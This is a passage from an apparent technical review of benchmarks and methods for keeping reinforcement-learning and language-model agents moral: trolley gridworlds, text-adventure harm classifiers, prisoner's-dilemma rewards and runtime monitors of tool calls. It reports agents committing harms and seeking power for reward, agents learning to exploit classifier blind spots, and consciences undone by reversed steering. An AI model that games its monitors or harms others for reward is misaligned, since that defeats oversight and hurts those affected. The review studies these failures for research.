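| Utility | SwitchStandard | 0.297 | 0.037 | 0.935 | 0.024 | 0.890 |
| Utility | PushOrSwitch | 0.249 | 0.163 | 0.946 | 0.037 | 0.873 |
| Utility | Switch7 | 0.051 | 0.042 | 0.786 | 0.042 | 0.470 |
| Utility with agent harm | SwitchSelfSacrifice | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.818 | 0.260 | 0.667 |
| Utility with agent harm | PushOrSwitchSelfSacrifice | 0.797 | 0.471 | 0.958 | 0.764 | 0.831 |
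| Dual-process | PushOrSwitch | 0.467 | 0.413 | 0.931 | 0.347 | 0.704 |
| Dual-process with agent harm | PushSelfSacrifice | 0.818 | 0.071 | 0.977 | 0.266 | 0.792 |
| Dual-process with agent harm | PushOrSwitchSelfSacrifice | 0.955 | 0.192 | 0.996 | 0.625 | 0.849 |

Shaped PPO came first in all 14 combinations, and CPO came second in 12. The random policy beat PPO-Lagrangian in 13 of them. In the self-sacrifice layouts, shaped PPO and CPO tended to protect humans by sacrificing themselves, while plain PPO protected itself.

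### Why the fixed penalty won

The metric favours an agent that simply minimises moral cost. All the norms in the four chains are prohibitions or instructions to minimise harm, so if each harm incurs its cost once, the metric equals 1 minus the ratio of the average cost per episode to the sum of the weights. A robot that never reaches its goal isn't penalised, so the results don't show the balance between reward and cost that constrained methods aim for.

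Designers still have to choose the penalty carefully. With the two norms above, a multiplier of 50 gives a push a cost of 10,000 and five deaths a cost of 50. MoralityGym also lets designers divide the cost by the sum of the weights. This reduces the cost of a push to about 49.8, which is less than the 100 points for reaching the goal, and the cost of five deaths to 0.25. Rosen and colleagues give the cost of a step as 1 in one place and 0.1 in another. If it is 1, five deaths have a lower cost than one step, so the robot wouldn't take an extra step to prevent them.

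The limit of zero is also a poor fit for dilemmas. In PushOrSwitch at least one person dies whatever the robot does, so no policy satisfies the constraint, and a constrained MDP doesn't rank the policies that exceed its limit. However, this doesn't explain the results for PPO-Lagrangian. With a limit of zero, the weight on cost can never fall, so the algorithm should eventually do little except minimise cost. Yet it scored the same as plain PPO, which receives no moral information, in four combinations and worse in six.

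The training settings may partly explain the results. The penalty weight on moral cost started at 0.001. Its listed learning rate was 15, and the optimiser typically changes a value by about the learning rate at each update. A million training steps allowed about 61 updates. At a rate of 15, the weight would pass 50 after four updates, but at a rate of 0.03 it would end below 2. The results look more like those of an agent whose weight stayed too low, so the listed rate could be a misprint. The Morality Gym documentation also shows an example with a cost limit of 0.1 instead of zero.

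The two constrained learners used a different software library and different settings from the other two trained agents. Rosen and colleagues list a Gaussian actor for the constrained learners. This kind of network outputs continuous numbers, but the robot has six separate actions, so some step has to convert the numbers into actions. Neighbouring numbers may stand for actions as different as waiting and pushing, which could make it hard to learn a precise sequence of moves.

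Only the comparison between plain and shaped PPO changes just one thing. The increase from 0.192 to 0.996 shows that the moral cost is a useful training signal. Rosen and colleagues conclude more broadly that existing methods for safe reinforcement learning often fail in moral dilemmas, but their evidence on constrained methods comes from two algorithms with one set of settings and a limit that was often impossible to meet. *GUARD* (2023), a benchmark with simulated robots, found the opposite order, with Lagrangian methods generally safer than CPO. Training shaped PPO in the same library as the constrained learners would help separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the software.

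### Why acting at random scored 0.955

In the last row of the table, the highest norm is "do not personally harm a human". To break it, a robot has to stand next to someone and push them so that they come to harm. A robot that moves at random rarely does this, and one that stands still never does. In a dilemma with two norms, the motionless robot would score at least 0.995 even if everyone died. In Switch7, by contrast, the robot has to operate levers correctly to save people, and the random policy scores only 0.051.

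With β = 0.01, the top norm has more than 100 times the weight of all the lower norms together, so the metric is almost the same as the score on the highest relevant norm. CPO therefore fell short on that norm by about 15%, compared with less than 5% for the random policy. Training probably made the robot better at reaching people and pushing them before it had fully learned not to. The task reward encourages pushing, because the robot loses 100 points when a trolley hits it and may gain by pushing someone else in front of the trolley. Plain PPO's score of 0.192 fits this explanation.

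Rosen and colleagues write that under this chain CPO had perfect scores on the norms about humans, which is puzzling because its averages ranged from 0.642 to 0.849. Both can be true only if its failures came from variants where the highest relevant norm concerned animals or robots.

Even the winning score of 0.996 is a poor measure of how well a robot follows the lower norms. With two norms, a robot would get the same score if it never pushed anyone and let four out of five people die. Rosen and colleagues also report the score for each norm separately, which is more informative. A robot that never moves would be a useful additional baseline.

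The metric also shares the main weakness of a limit on average cost. MoralityGym evaluates a policy over 100 episodes by default. If the robot kills someone once in every 100 episodes on average, about 37% of such evaluations contain no killing.

### Dilemmas between equal norms

Rosen and colleagues acknowledge that a morality chain can't represent a tragic dilemma in which the conflicting norms have equal force. They mention the novel *Sophie's Choice*, in which a mother has to choose which of her two children will die. A chain would have to rank the duty to one child above the duty to the other. With the usual weights, saving the favoured child would score 0.995 and saving the other 0.005, although nothing justifies the difference. With equal weights, either choice would score 0.5, which would still not reflect that both are terrible.

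They also note that their framework leaves out emotion, moral development and social context. Pushing a person and flipping a lever differ in more than how personal the harm is. Philosophers also discuss whether the agent causes the death and is responsible for it, but the benchmark includes only a simple norm about harm caused by a personal action.

### Obligations with a probability threshold

Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, also maximise a task reward under a constraint, but they state the constraint in a branching-time logic called probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). While an LTL formula is true or false of one trajectory, a PCTL formula can describe the probability of all the trajectories that start in a state. For example,

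P≥0.85(¬hazard U goal)

is true in a state if the agent has at least an 85% chance of reaching the goal from there without entering a hazard first. The obligations come from a deontic logic in which an agent ought to bring about whatever holds when it acts optimally. The algorithm itself uses only the PCTL formula inside the obligation.

Probabilities suit some norms, such as Makarova and Abbas's example that a home-care robot should serve breakfast after the shower on most days. But for grave harms, a probability threshold below 1 has the same drawback as a cost limit above zero, since P≥0.9(G ¬pushed) allows a push in up to one episode in ten.

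The algorithm needs a model of the environment with its transition probabilities. It begins with a policy that satisfies the formula from the starting state and then repeats these steps for each state:

1. Calculate the probability of satisfying the formula from every state under the current policy.
2. For each action available in this state, calculate the probability if the agent takes that action and then follows the current policy.
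3. Keep the actions whose probability is at least the threshold. If the formula can no longer come true from this state, keep all actions.
4. Switch to the remaining action with the highest Q-value if this increases the expected reward.

Makarova and Abbas give a proof that the algorithm ends with a policy that satisfies the constraint and is a local optimum, meaning that no change in a single state would increase the reward without breaking the constraint. A very different policy might still be better.

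The proof has a gap because step 3 compares each state's probability with the threshold, while the constraint applies to the starting state. Suppose a robot must deliver medicine with probability at least 0.85. It reaches the lift 90% of the time and otherwise breaks down. From the lift, a slow route always succeeds, and a quick route succeeds 85% of the time but earns more reward. The slow route gives an overall probability of 0.9. The algorithm accepts the quick route because 0.85 meets the threshold, but the overall probability drops to 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765. Shields that judge each risk separately can let the total risk exceed a limit in the same way.

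Step 3 also leaves the agent free to do whatever earns the most reward once it has entered a hazard, because it can no longer satisfy ¬hazard U goal. A contrary-to-duty obligation, which applies after another obligation has been violated, would need a separate formula.

The tests used two MDPs, one with four states and one with six. On the smaller one, the algorithm found the best permitted policy for both formulas that Makarova and Abbas tried. On the larger one, when the agent had to reach a certain state with a probability of at least 0.3, the algorithm got stuck at a policy worth 26.03, while the best permitted policy was worth 78.71.

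To escape such local optima, the algorithm sometimes picks a random action from those that pass step 3. With the best setting, it found the optimal policy for the formula with the hazard in 42 of 100 runs. Checking this was possible only because the MDPs were small enough to list every policy.

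## Learned judgements of harmful choices in text-adventure games

In the trolley problems, the simulation recorded every push and every death, so designers could write norms that referred to them. A text adventure describes thousands of possible actions in ordinary sentences, and nobody can write a rule for each one. Researchers have therefore trained classifiers, programs that sort texts into categories, on examples that people labelled harmful or harmless. As the agent plays, the classifier steers it away from harmful choices.

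### The artificial conscience in Jiminy Cricket

In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021), Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues assembled 25 text adventures that Infocom made in the 1980s. The player reads a description of a place, types a command such as "take lamp", and earns points by solving puzzles.

Points in these games are a poor guide to whether an action is moral. One game rewards the player for gruesomely killing a lizard, and another gives no points for helping an old man. When Hendrycks and colleagues followed expert players' solutions, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral.

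To measure harmful choices in text-adventure games, a team of students learned the games' programming language and spent six months marking morally relevant events in more than 400,000 lines of source code. Each label records whether the event is good or bad, whether it affects the player or others, and its degree of seriousness from 1 to 3. Murder has degree 3, theft 2 and attempted theft 1. The team labelled an action as bad if it had some bad aspect, even if there might be good reasons for it. An agent's immorality score is the sum of the degrees of everything bad it does to others in one episode.

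The agent has no access to these labels, because Hendrycks and colleagues considered such dense human feedback unrealistic. Its "artificial conscience" is a language model trained on short everyday scenarios paired with moral judgements. For each possible command, the model takes a sentence such as "I take the lamp." as input and returns a score for how immoral the action is. If the score exceeds a threshold, the agent subtracts 10 from the command's Q-value, which effectively bans it.

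The agents played each game from five starting points, with at most 100 commands per episode:

| Player | Immorality | Share of game completed |
|---|---|---|
| Random commands | 2.75 | 0.9% |
| Trained on points | 3.13 | 3.7% |
| Trained with the conscience | 1.90 | 3.6% |
| Trained with the games' own labels as conscience | 0.13 | 3.5% |
| Human expert | 14.12 | 100% |

Hendrycks and colleagues write that the conscience reduced immorality by 64%, but the reduction calculated from these averages is 39%. Two games, *Starcross* and *Moonmist*, account for just over half of that reduction. Across the other 23 games, immorality fell by about a quarter, and in three of them the agent with the conscience behaved worse.

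The conscience barely reduced progress, but every trained agent completed less than 4% of the games on average. The expert solutions contain few unnecessary immoral acts and still score 14.12 for immorality, which suggests that finishing the games requires a good deal of wrongdoing. An agent strictly banned from immoral acts would probably get stuck later in the games.

The agent that used the games' own labels did almost no harm, so the weak point was the classifier. It had answered only 63.4% of a difficult set of moral questions correctly. Its only input was the command, and "I take the wallet." doesn't show whether the player is stealing the wallet or already owns it.

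Hendrycks and colleagues also tried deducting 0.5 from the agent's reward after each immoral action. This worked less well, with an immorality score of 2.15 using the classifier and 1.26 using the games' labels. But a deduction comes after the action, so it can reflect consequences that the command doesn't reveal.

### Summing harm over a trajectory in MACHIAVELLI

In 2023 Pan and colleagues released MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text games with more than 572,000 scenes. The player picks from a short menu of choices instead of typing. Each choice leads to a fixed next scene and has that scene's moral labels, as *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) explains.

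Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, summarise how the benchmark scores a trajectory:

- **Violations** are the number of scenes in which the player breaks a moral rule. There are thirteen kinds, including killing, deception, stealing and broken promises.
- **Disutility** is the number of scenes in which the player's actions make other characters worse off.
- **Power** is the sum, over all scenes, of the player's physical impact, money, influence on others' well-being and social influence. The benchmark averages it over several trajectories.

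Unlike the degrees in Jiminy Cricket, the violation count weights a white lie and a murder equally. Disutility likewise treats a scene where one person loses a coat the same as one where a village burns down. The power score adds quantities that have no common unit. Longer games also produce higher totals, so researchers report each score relative to that of an agent that chooses at random, which is set at 100.

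Pan and colleagues found that agents trained to earn points do more harm than agents that act at random. Mujtaba and colleagues repeated the comparison on ten of the games. Their trained agents collected 29.7% of the available points, compared with 12.0% for random play, but committed 62% more violations and caused 77% more disutility. The researchers think this is because the games often award points for unethical choices. The excess varies greatly between games. For killing, the trained agents averaged 162 with a standard deviation of 190 across the ten games, so a few games must account for much of the excess.

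### Mixing two policies

Mujtaba and colleagues wanted to steer agents that had already finished training. They trained one classifier for each kind of violation, using games outside the test set. During play, the agent chooses action a with probability

π(a) = (1 − α) × P_RL(a) + α × P_attribute(a).

The softmax function converts the agent's Q-values into the probabilities P_RL, and the classifier's scores into P_attribute. It raises e to each number and divides each result by their sum. The classifier's scores are negated first, so that a choice rated as a likely killing gets a low probability. The weight α ranges from 0, which leaves the agent unchanged, to 1, which makes the choice depend only on the classifier.

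Suppose the agent meets a guard, and the classifier looks for killings:

| Choice | Q-value | P_RL | Killing score | P_attribute | Probability with α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill the guard | 4 | 84.4% | 3 | 0.2% | 42.3% |
| Sneak past | 2 | 11.4% | −2 | 26.8% | 19.1% |
| Turn back | 1 | 4.2% | −3 | 73.0% | 38.6% |

The classifier assigns almost no probability to killing the guard, but this is still the agent's most likely choice. The mixture can never lower an action's probability below (1 − α) × P_RL, so with any α below 1 the method makes violations rarer but doesn't rule them out. With α = 1 the agent almost never kills the guard, but it also ignores its Q-values. It is then more likely to turn back than to sneak past only because the classifier scores turning back as even less like a killing.

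Here are the averages for the ten games, with violations, power and disutility relative to the random agent's 100:

| Agent | Points | Violations | Power | Disutility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained on points | 29.7 | 162 | 164 | 177 |
| Trained with a conscience | 27.7 | 106 | 106 | 106 |
| Shaped, α = 0.2 | 19.2 | 106 | 103 | 118 |
| Shaped, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 | 96 | 102 |
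| Shaped, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 | 88 | 96 |
| Shaped with the true labels | 13.1 | 82 | 89 | 66 |

Pan and colleagues' agent with a conscience works like the one in Jiminy Cricket. Its classifiers predict violations, disutility and power, and the agent subtracts a penalty from the Q-values of flagged choices during training.

### What each method gives up

On these totals, the conscience seems to offer the better trade-off, although Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that their method aligns agents better. The conscience removed 56 of the plain agent's 62 excess violations and lowered the game score by two points. Shaping with α = 0.2 reached the same violation total but lowered the score by more than ten points.

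The mixture loses so many points because it applies in every scene, even when every choice is harmless. With α = 0.2, the agent makes a fifth of its choices without regard to its Q-values, which lowers its score by about a third. With α = 1, it scores no better than random play, as one would expect, since it no longer uses what it learned. The conscience lowers the value of flagged choices only. It also works during training, so the agent can learn other ways to earn points. This matters a great deal, since Dargasz's delivery robot delivered nothing when a shield was applied only after training.

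The totals are somewhat unfair to shaping, though. Each shaped agent followed a single classifier, and the violation total is an average over agents that were each avoiding a different wrong. The next table gives each shaped agent's score on the wrong it was avoiding:

| Wrong | Trained on points | With a conscience | Shaped, α = 0.5 | Shaped, α = 1 | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killing | 162 | 102 | 101 | 50 | 30 |
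| Physical harm | 180 | 113 | 85 | 62 | 43 |
| Deception | 142 | 98 | 79 | 65 | 34 |
| Stealing | 134 | 105 | 93 | 71 | 43 |
| Unfairness | 172 | 121 | 100 | 90 | 23 |

Full shaping halves killing relative to random play, but the total number of violations hardly changes. In these results, killing and physical harm tend to go down when deception and spying go up. Mujtaba and colleagues think this is because the games often offer a lie as the milder alternative to violence. Replacing a killing with a lie is a moral improvement, but the two count equally as violations.

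An owner who objects to several wrongs could use several classifiers at once, but the method averages their probabilities, which weakens each objection. Suppose ten classifiers score the three choices above, and only the killing classifier distinguishes between them. The other nine give each choice a probability of one third, so even with α = 1 the agent kills the guard 30% of the time, compared with 33% if it chose at random. A single serious objection should be enough to exclude an action, but under averaging it isn't. Mujtaba and colleagues tested only pairs of classifiers.

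The strength of shaping is that the owner can change what the agent avoids without retraining it, whereas the conscience needs a new training run for every game and every change of values. But shaping can also steer an agent towards harm if the preference is reversed. When Mujtaba and colleagues did this to agents with a conscience, using α = 0.8, killing rose to 163 and deception to 162, which matches or exceeds the plain agent's levels. Whoever controls the classifiers can therefore undo a conscience acquired in training.

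Agents shaped with the true labels made no classification errors, yet they still killed 30% as often as random players. Some scenes offer only harmful choices, and the method doesn't look ahead to avoid those scenes, much as the supervisor let Pac-Man walk into corridors. In Jiminy Cricket, shaping with the games' own labels nearly eliminated harm, perhaps because a player who can type any command almost always has a harmless one available.

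A backward search, like the one that found the safe places in the merchant's forest, could identify which of the remaining killings are avoidable. MACHIAVELLI suits this because every choice has a fixed result. The search would need the true labels and would have to track the game's stored information about the player, so it could provide a standard for evaluating agents but could not be used to run one in an unfamiliar world.

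### Results with newer language models

Mujtaba and colleagues also had a language model play, but they used Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023. It earned 12.8% of the points and committed 104% as many violations as the random agent, so it was playing more or less at random. Telling it to be a good and moral person reduced its violations to 97%. Neither figure is good evidence of how a model that can play the games would behave.

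Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *TextQuests*, gave the 25 Jiminy Cricket games to much stronger models. They told the models to finish the game and said nothing about morality. The harm score again adds up the degrees of harmful actions. These are the results without hints:

| Model | Progress after 500 steps | Harm after 500 steps | Progress after 800 steps | Harm after 800 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
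| GPT-5 | 37.8% | 17.2 | 41.2% | 26.2 |
| o3 | 30.9% | 18.7 | 35.7% | 25.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.7% | 16.0 | 27.4% | 26.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2% | 15.9 | 25.4% | 39.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.9% | 12.0 | 21.1% | 17.6 |

These models got much further than the agents of 2021. With the games' official hint booklets, GPT-5 reached 70% and completed five games. But harm kept accumulating after progress had nearly stopped. In its last 300 steps, Gemini 2.5 Pro advanced by about two percentage points and did more harm than in its first 500, so most of that harm can't have been necessary for progress. Models that got equally far also did very different amounts of harm. Grok 4 reached 31.2% with a harm score of 30.4, compared with 18.7 for o3.

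The models could return to any earlier point in the game. The harm score covers every harmful action a model takes, so a killing that it then undoes presumably still counts. That is right if the aim is to find out what the model will do, even though the killing is not part of the story that continues. The designer has to define the trajectory as either the story that remains or everything the model tried before it is clear whether a run satisfies a safety property.

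The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes a public dashboard that runs both MACHIAVELLI and the TextQuests harm test on new models. The newsletter reports only the average of these and four unrelated tests, including one on virology. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best average at the time, 33.6 out of 100, but the average doesn't show how the model behaves in the games.

For a test of steering on a recent model, Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play MACHIAVELLI games under the supervision of five instances of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Each overseer scores every choice on one moral dimension, such as honesty or fairness. The method also needs a reference choice, which is the one with the fewest violations in that scene. The agent then picks the choice with the highest value of

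its own score − λ × (total difference between the overseers' scores for this choice and for the reference choice).

As in the Lagrangian methods, λ is an adjustable weight on violations, but here the algorithm changes it after every step of play. With a target rate of 10%, each violation raises λ by 0.09 and each step without a violation lowers it by 0.01.

In one game, over ten runs of 100 steps, the results were:

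| Target rate of violations | Actual rate | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| None (no oversight) | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the reference choice | 0% | 35.0 |

The rate of violations fell by about 40% with no loss of reward, and by half with a moderate loss. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 itself identified the violations in this test, so its score may omit any wrong that the model overlooks as a player. The penalty also applies to differences in either direction, so the agent is penalised for an unusually generous act if the overseers rate it as better than the reference choice.

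Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of violations can't exceed the target if the reference choice is always safe and every violation is reported to the algorithm. Like other limits on an average, this guarantee lets the agent offset violations with steps that have none. With a 10% target, for example, nine steps without a violation lower λ by as much as one violation raises it. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is less suited to very rare catastrophes.

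### How errors accumulate

Unlike a shield built from a correct model, a classifier can stop only the violations it detects. The classifiers that Mujtaba and colleagues trained detected 89.6% of violations on average, and the 10.4% they missed can add up over the many choices in a game.

Suppose an agent faces 20 choices in which the most rewarding option is harmful, and it takes that option whenever the classifier misses it. If the classifier catches 90% of violations and its errors are independent, the agent has a 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, chance of avoiding all 20 harmful options. With the classifier for killing, which catches 94.2% of violations, the chance would be 30%. With the classifier for fairness, which catches only 66.7%, it would be about 3 in 10,000. For a 95% chance of avoiding every harmful option, the classifier would have to catch 99.7% of violations in a game with 20 such choices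 and 99.95% in a game with 100.

The errors are probably not independent. A classifier that misses one politely worded threat is likely to miss the next. In the extreme case, it might recognise every violation in 90% of games and none in the remaining 10%. Then 90% of games would be free of harm instead of 12%, but the average number of missed violations would still be two per game. The misses would all fall in a few very bad games, which might be worse if the harms compound.

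An agent that looks for reward can also make the classifier less reliable than it was in testing. If a scene offers three harmful options and the classifier independently has a 10% chance of missing each, the chance that it misses at least one is 27%, and one is enough for the agent to exploit. Training with a conscience gives the agent thousands of attempts to find such gaps, and it can learn to choose the harmful actions the classifier misses because they keep their full Q-value. Shaping after training avoids this problem because the policy never adapts to the classifier.

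Making the classifier more sensitive would catch more violations but also raise more false alarms, which were already very common. Killings made up only about 100 of some 20,000 choices in the data. The published scores imply that only about 11% of the classifier's alarms were correct for killing, about 6% for stealing and about 1% for unfairness. Mujtaba and colleagues consider false alarms the lesser risk because they only make the agent more cautious. That is reasonable for a mixture of policies in a game, but if the classifier worked as a shield, most of its interventions would be mistakes, and an owner might soon switch it off.

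### Wrongs that no single scene reveals

The classifiers for MACHIAVELLI take one scene and one choice as input, up to 1,000 tokens (word fragments), so even a classifier with no errors on that input can miss harm that depends on earlier scenes. Suppose the player promises to hide a fugitive, and forty scenes later an officer asks whether anyone is in the cellar. If the later scene doesn't mention the promise, telling the truth looks harmless, and a deception classifier would steer the agent towards it.

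MACHIAVELLI has a label for broken promises, but Mujtaba and colleagues left it out because it was one of the rarest labels. Their results therefore exclude the kind of violation that most clearly depends on past events.

The designer could add memory, as with the household robot's record of whether it had knocked. One classifier would detect promises and set a "promised" label. Another would detect betrayals, and a temporal formula would forbid a betrayal once the label was true. The rule would then be explicit, and the classifiers would only supply the facts. But the agent would have to recognise both the promise and the betrayal, and if it recognised each 90% of the time, it would catch only 81% of breaches. False alarms would also do more damage, because if the first classifier mistook a joke for a promise, the rule would bind the agent for the rest of the game.

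Other wrongs consist of many acceptable steps. A player might befriend a judge, buy a newspaper and take command of the city guard, each in an unobjectionable scene. MACHIAVELLI's power score would include the total at the end, but a classifier that evaluates each choice separately has no basis for flagging any of them. If the agent's state included a running total of its power, "never hold more than this much power" would be a safety property that the agent could check at every step. The designer would first need a better measure than one that adds money to social influence, and would then have to pick the limit.

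Failures to help are also easy to miss, because none of MACHIAVELLI's named violations covers them except lying by omission. An agent could walk past every injured stranger in a game without being marked for killing, stealing or any other named violation. Similarly, the delivery robot passed a check on single moves while it walked away from a swimmer.

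## Moral rewards and rule checks for language-model agents

A language model playing a text adventure can harm only fictional characters, but one connected to real software can delete files, pay bills and issue refunds. Here too, a series of harmless-looking steps can add up to something seriously wrong.

A language model produces text one token at a time. It becomes an agent when a program treats some of that text as commands, or tool calls, carries them out and adds the results to the text the model reads next. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, describe this in reinforcement learning terms. An action is a tool call, which consists of a tool and its arguments, such as "delete file" and the file's name. The trajectory starts with the user's task, then alternates between calls and results until the model makes a final call to end the work. The policy gives each possible next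 call a probability that depends on the trajectory so far. The household robot needed an extra variable to record whether it had knocked, but a language model can find such facts in the earlier text, though it may overlook them.

Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, check rules on the sequence of tool calls because the model's reasoning affects the outside world only through those calls. They prove that if a rule is a safety property and the environment behaves as the designer assumed, checking it while the agent works and checking it on the finished record always give the same verdict.

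A designer can use rewards to change the policy during training, or check each call while the agent works.

### Moral rewards in the prisoner's dilemma

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, took the first approach with Gemma 2, a small model with two billion parameters. Developers usually train chat models on people's ratings of answers, which leaves the values implicit. Tennant and colleagues instead wrote the values down as rewards. Their model played the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect:

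| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Model cooperates | 3 points each | model 0, partner 4 |
| Model defects | model 4, partner 0 | 1 point each |

The prompt contained these points and both players' previous moves. It named the moves "action1" and "action2" so that the model could not simply repeat what it had read about the prisoner's dilemma. The researchers compared four rewards:

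- **Game:** the model's own points.
- **Deontological:** −3 if the model defects after its partner cooperated in the previous round, and 0 otherwise.
- **Utilitarian:** both players' points added together.
- **Game and deontological:** the model's own points, minus 3 for the same violation.

An answer that was neither of the two moves received −6.

In the main experiment, the partner played tit-for-tat, copying the model's previous move. The model rewarded for its own points learned to defect. The model trained with the deontological reward almost never defected against a partner that had just cooperated, and it learned to cooperate in general, although the reward did not require that. The utilitarian reward led to mutual cooperation. With the combined reward, the model cooperated and defected about equally often but still avoided defecting against a cooperator. Switching from selfish to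 moral rewards halfway through training partly reversed the model's tendency to defect.

The selfish model's behaviour is odd, because defecting is a poor strategy against tit-for-tat. Over five rounds, constant cooperation earns at least 12 points and constant defection at most 8. The model probably learned to maximise the points from each round separately. In a single round, defecting earns one point more than cooperating, whatever the partner does. For such a model, any penalty above 1, such as the 3 used here, means that obeying the rule earns more than breaking it.

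### A rule with one step of memory

The deontological rule can be written as

G(partner cooperates → X ¬(model defects)).

The model must not defect in the round after its partner cooperates. This is a safety property because the first such defection completes a bad prefix, which later cooperation cannot undo.

A checker needs to store only the partner's last move. Suppose that in rounds 1 to 3 the partner cooperates, defects and cooperates again, while the model cooperates twice and then defects. The model has not broken the rule, because its defection in round 3 follows the partner's defection in round 2. If it defects again in round 4, it breaks the rule, because the partner cooperated in round 3. Detecting this violation requires information from round 3, which the model's prompt includes in round 4, so an ordinary Markov reward can penalise it.

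Tennant and colleagues point out that the utilitarian reward is harder to use in practice because it requires knowing how much both players received. Like the duty to rescue people as fast as possible, this reward makes some trajectories better than others but sets no limit that a trajectory could violate.

*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) cites earlier findings that ethical constraints can make models more cooperative but also easier to exploit. In later tests, the utilitarian model cooperated almost regardless of what its partner had done. A partner who always defected would get 4 points a round, and the model would get none. The deontological rule allows the model to defect against such a partner from the second round on.

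### How far the training carried over

Tennant and colleagues then gave the moves new names and tested the models on four other games with different points, against a partner who moved at random. The deontological model still almost never defected against a partner who had just cooperated. The utilitarian model also complied with this rule, by cooperating nearly all the time. But constant cooperation is a bad way to maximise the players' combined points in one of the games, where each player gets 4 points if both defect, 1 if both cooperate, and none if their moves differ.

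The deontological rule makes little moral sense in that game either. Against a partner who moves at random, defecting earns each player 2 points on average, while cooperating earns each only half a point, so a model that obeys the rule leaves both players worse off. "Defect" is now just the name of the second move and no longer means betrayal. The low rate of violations therefore shows only that the model kept following the rule in a new game.

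Other tests suggest that the models had partly learned the names and positions of the moves. When the researchers swapped the meanings of "action1" and "action2", the selfish model appeared very moral and the moral models appeared worse. Reversing the rows and columns of the points table made the selfish models look more cooperative than the moral ones. In a prompt about cleaning a shared flat, with no points, the models' choices were closer to random but still leaned in the direction of their training.

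*MoralReason* (2025) objects that the training and test games were too similar to prove that the model had learned a general moral principle. Changing the training method alone would not answer this objection. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o to reproduce the best decisions under a selfish or a moral utility function, but its training examples also came from a prisoner's dilemma.

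### Checking tool calls as they happen

Moral rewards make violations rarer but do not stop an agent that is about to commit one. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a monitor that can stop violations by agents that use "skills", which are packages of tools with written instructions. The instructions may require the agent to ask before deleting anything, but usually nothing enforces them.

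VIGIL works as follows:

1. It records each tool call as an event with an action, named arguments, an output, and a status (success or error). Reading a file produces the same kind of event whether the agent uses a special tool or types a command.
2. A language model translates the written rules into formulas. It may use only actions, arguments and values that occur in the trajectory, and a program rejects any formula that does not fit them.
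3. Before a call takes effect, a solver checks whether the trajectory, including the pending call, is consistent with each formula. A solver is a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together.
4. If the trajectory contradicts a formula, VIGIL blocks the call and reports which rule it would break. The operator can then stop the agent, ask the user or let the agent try something else.

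The language model therefore helps to write the rules but has no part in the verdicts.

Most rules fit one of six standard forms, including these four:

| Form | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Absence | A never happens |
| Precedence | A happens only if B has happened before |
| Response | every A is followed by a B |
| Until | after A, C must not happen until B has happened |

Li and colleagues describe all their rules as safety properties of finite trajectories. But by the usual definition, a rule that requires a response without setting a deadline is a liveness property, and VIGIL can check it only when the trajectory ends.

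Their main example is an agent that finds moving objects in video from a car. It first estimates how the camera moved, then uses the estimate to tell moving objects from the background, and finally checks the format of the result. The rules require the agent to validate the estimate before using it, but no call does so, even though each call looks correct and the final check succeeds. A car that relied on the result might mistake a pedestrian for part of the background.

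### Six steps with two files

The rule "no irreversible action on an object without prior approval for it" is a precedence rule. For each object o, it requires

(¬irreversible(o) U approved(o)) ∨ G ¬irreversible(o).

This is the household rule about knocking, applied separately to each object. VIGIL's language uses a variable x to link the approval to the deletion, so deleting file x is allowed only after an approval for file x.

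Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a folder that contains files A and B:

| Step | Event | Approved before this step | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent lists the files | none | allowed |
| 2 | The user approves deleting A | none | recorded |
| 3 | The agent tries to delete A | A | allowed |
| 4 | The agent tries to delete B | A | blocked |
| 5 | The user approves deleting B | A | recorded |
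| 6 | The agent tries to delete B | A, B | allowed |

At step 4, the formula requires an earlier approval for B. The only recorded approval is for A, so the solver finds a contradiction and VIGIL blocks the call before it takes effect. If the agent had deleted B, the first four steps would have been a bad prefix, and the approval at step 5 would have come too late.

The calls at steps 4 and 6 are identical, so a filter that checks only the pending call must allow both or block both. A monitor that records whether the user has approved something, but not what, would allow step 4. The rule about defecting needed one step of memory, whereas this one needs a list of approved objects that may grow throughout the trajectory.

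Under the formula, an approval never expires, so permission given in January still counts in June. If the label "approved" records only the object, permission to email file A also allows the agent to delete it. And if the monitor treats the agent's request for approval as an approval, it will allow the deletion even when the user answers "no". The designer has to tie the approval to the user's answer and to a particular action, and perhaps to a time limit.

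### How many violations VIGIL finds

Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 recorded trajectories, 72 of which contained a violation. They compared it with AgentSpec and Progent, two rule systems that check each call when the agent proposes it, and with a language model that read each whole trajectory.

| Monitor | Violations found (of 72) | False alarms (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Language model as judge | 48 | 5 |
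| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

VIGIL's advantage comes from keeping a record of the trajectory and connecting the values in it. When Li and colleagues removed the arguments from the events, VIGIL found only 64% of the violations. On two other benchmarks, where a single call usually reveals the violation, it barely beat the best alternative.

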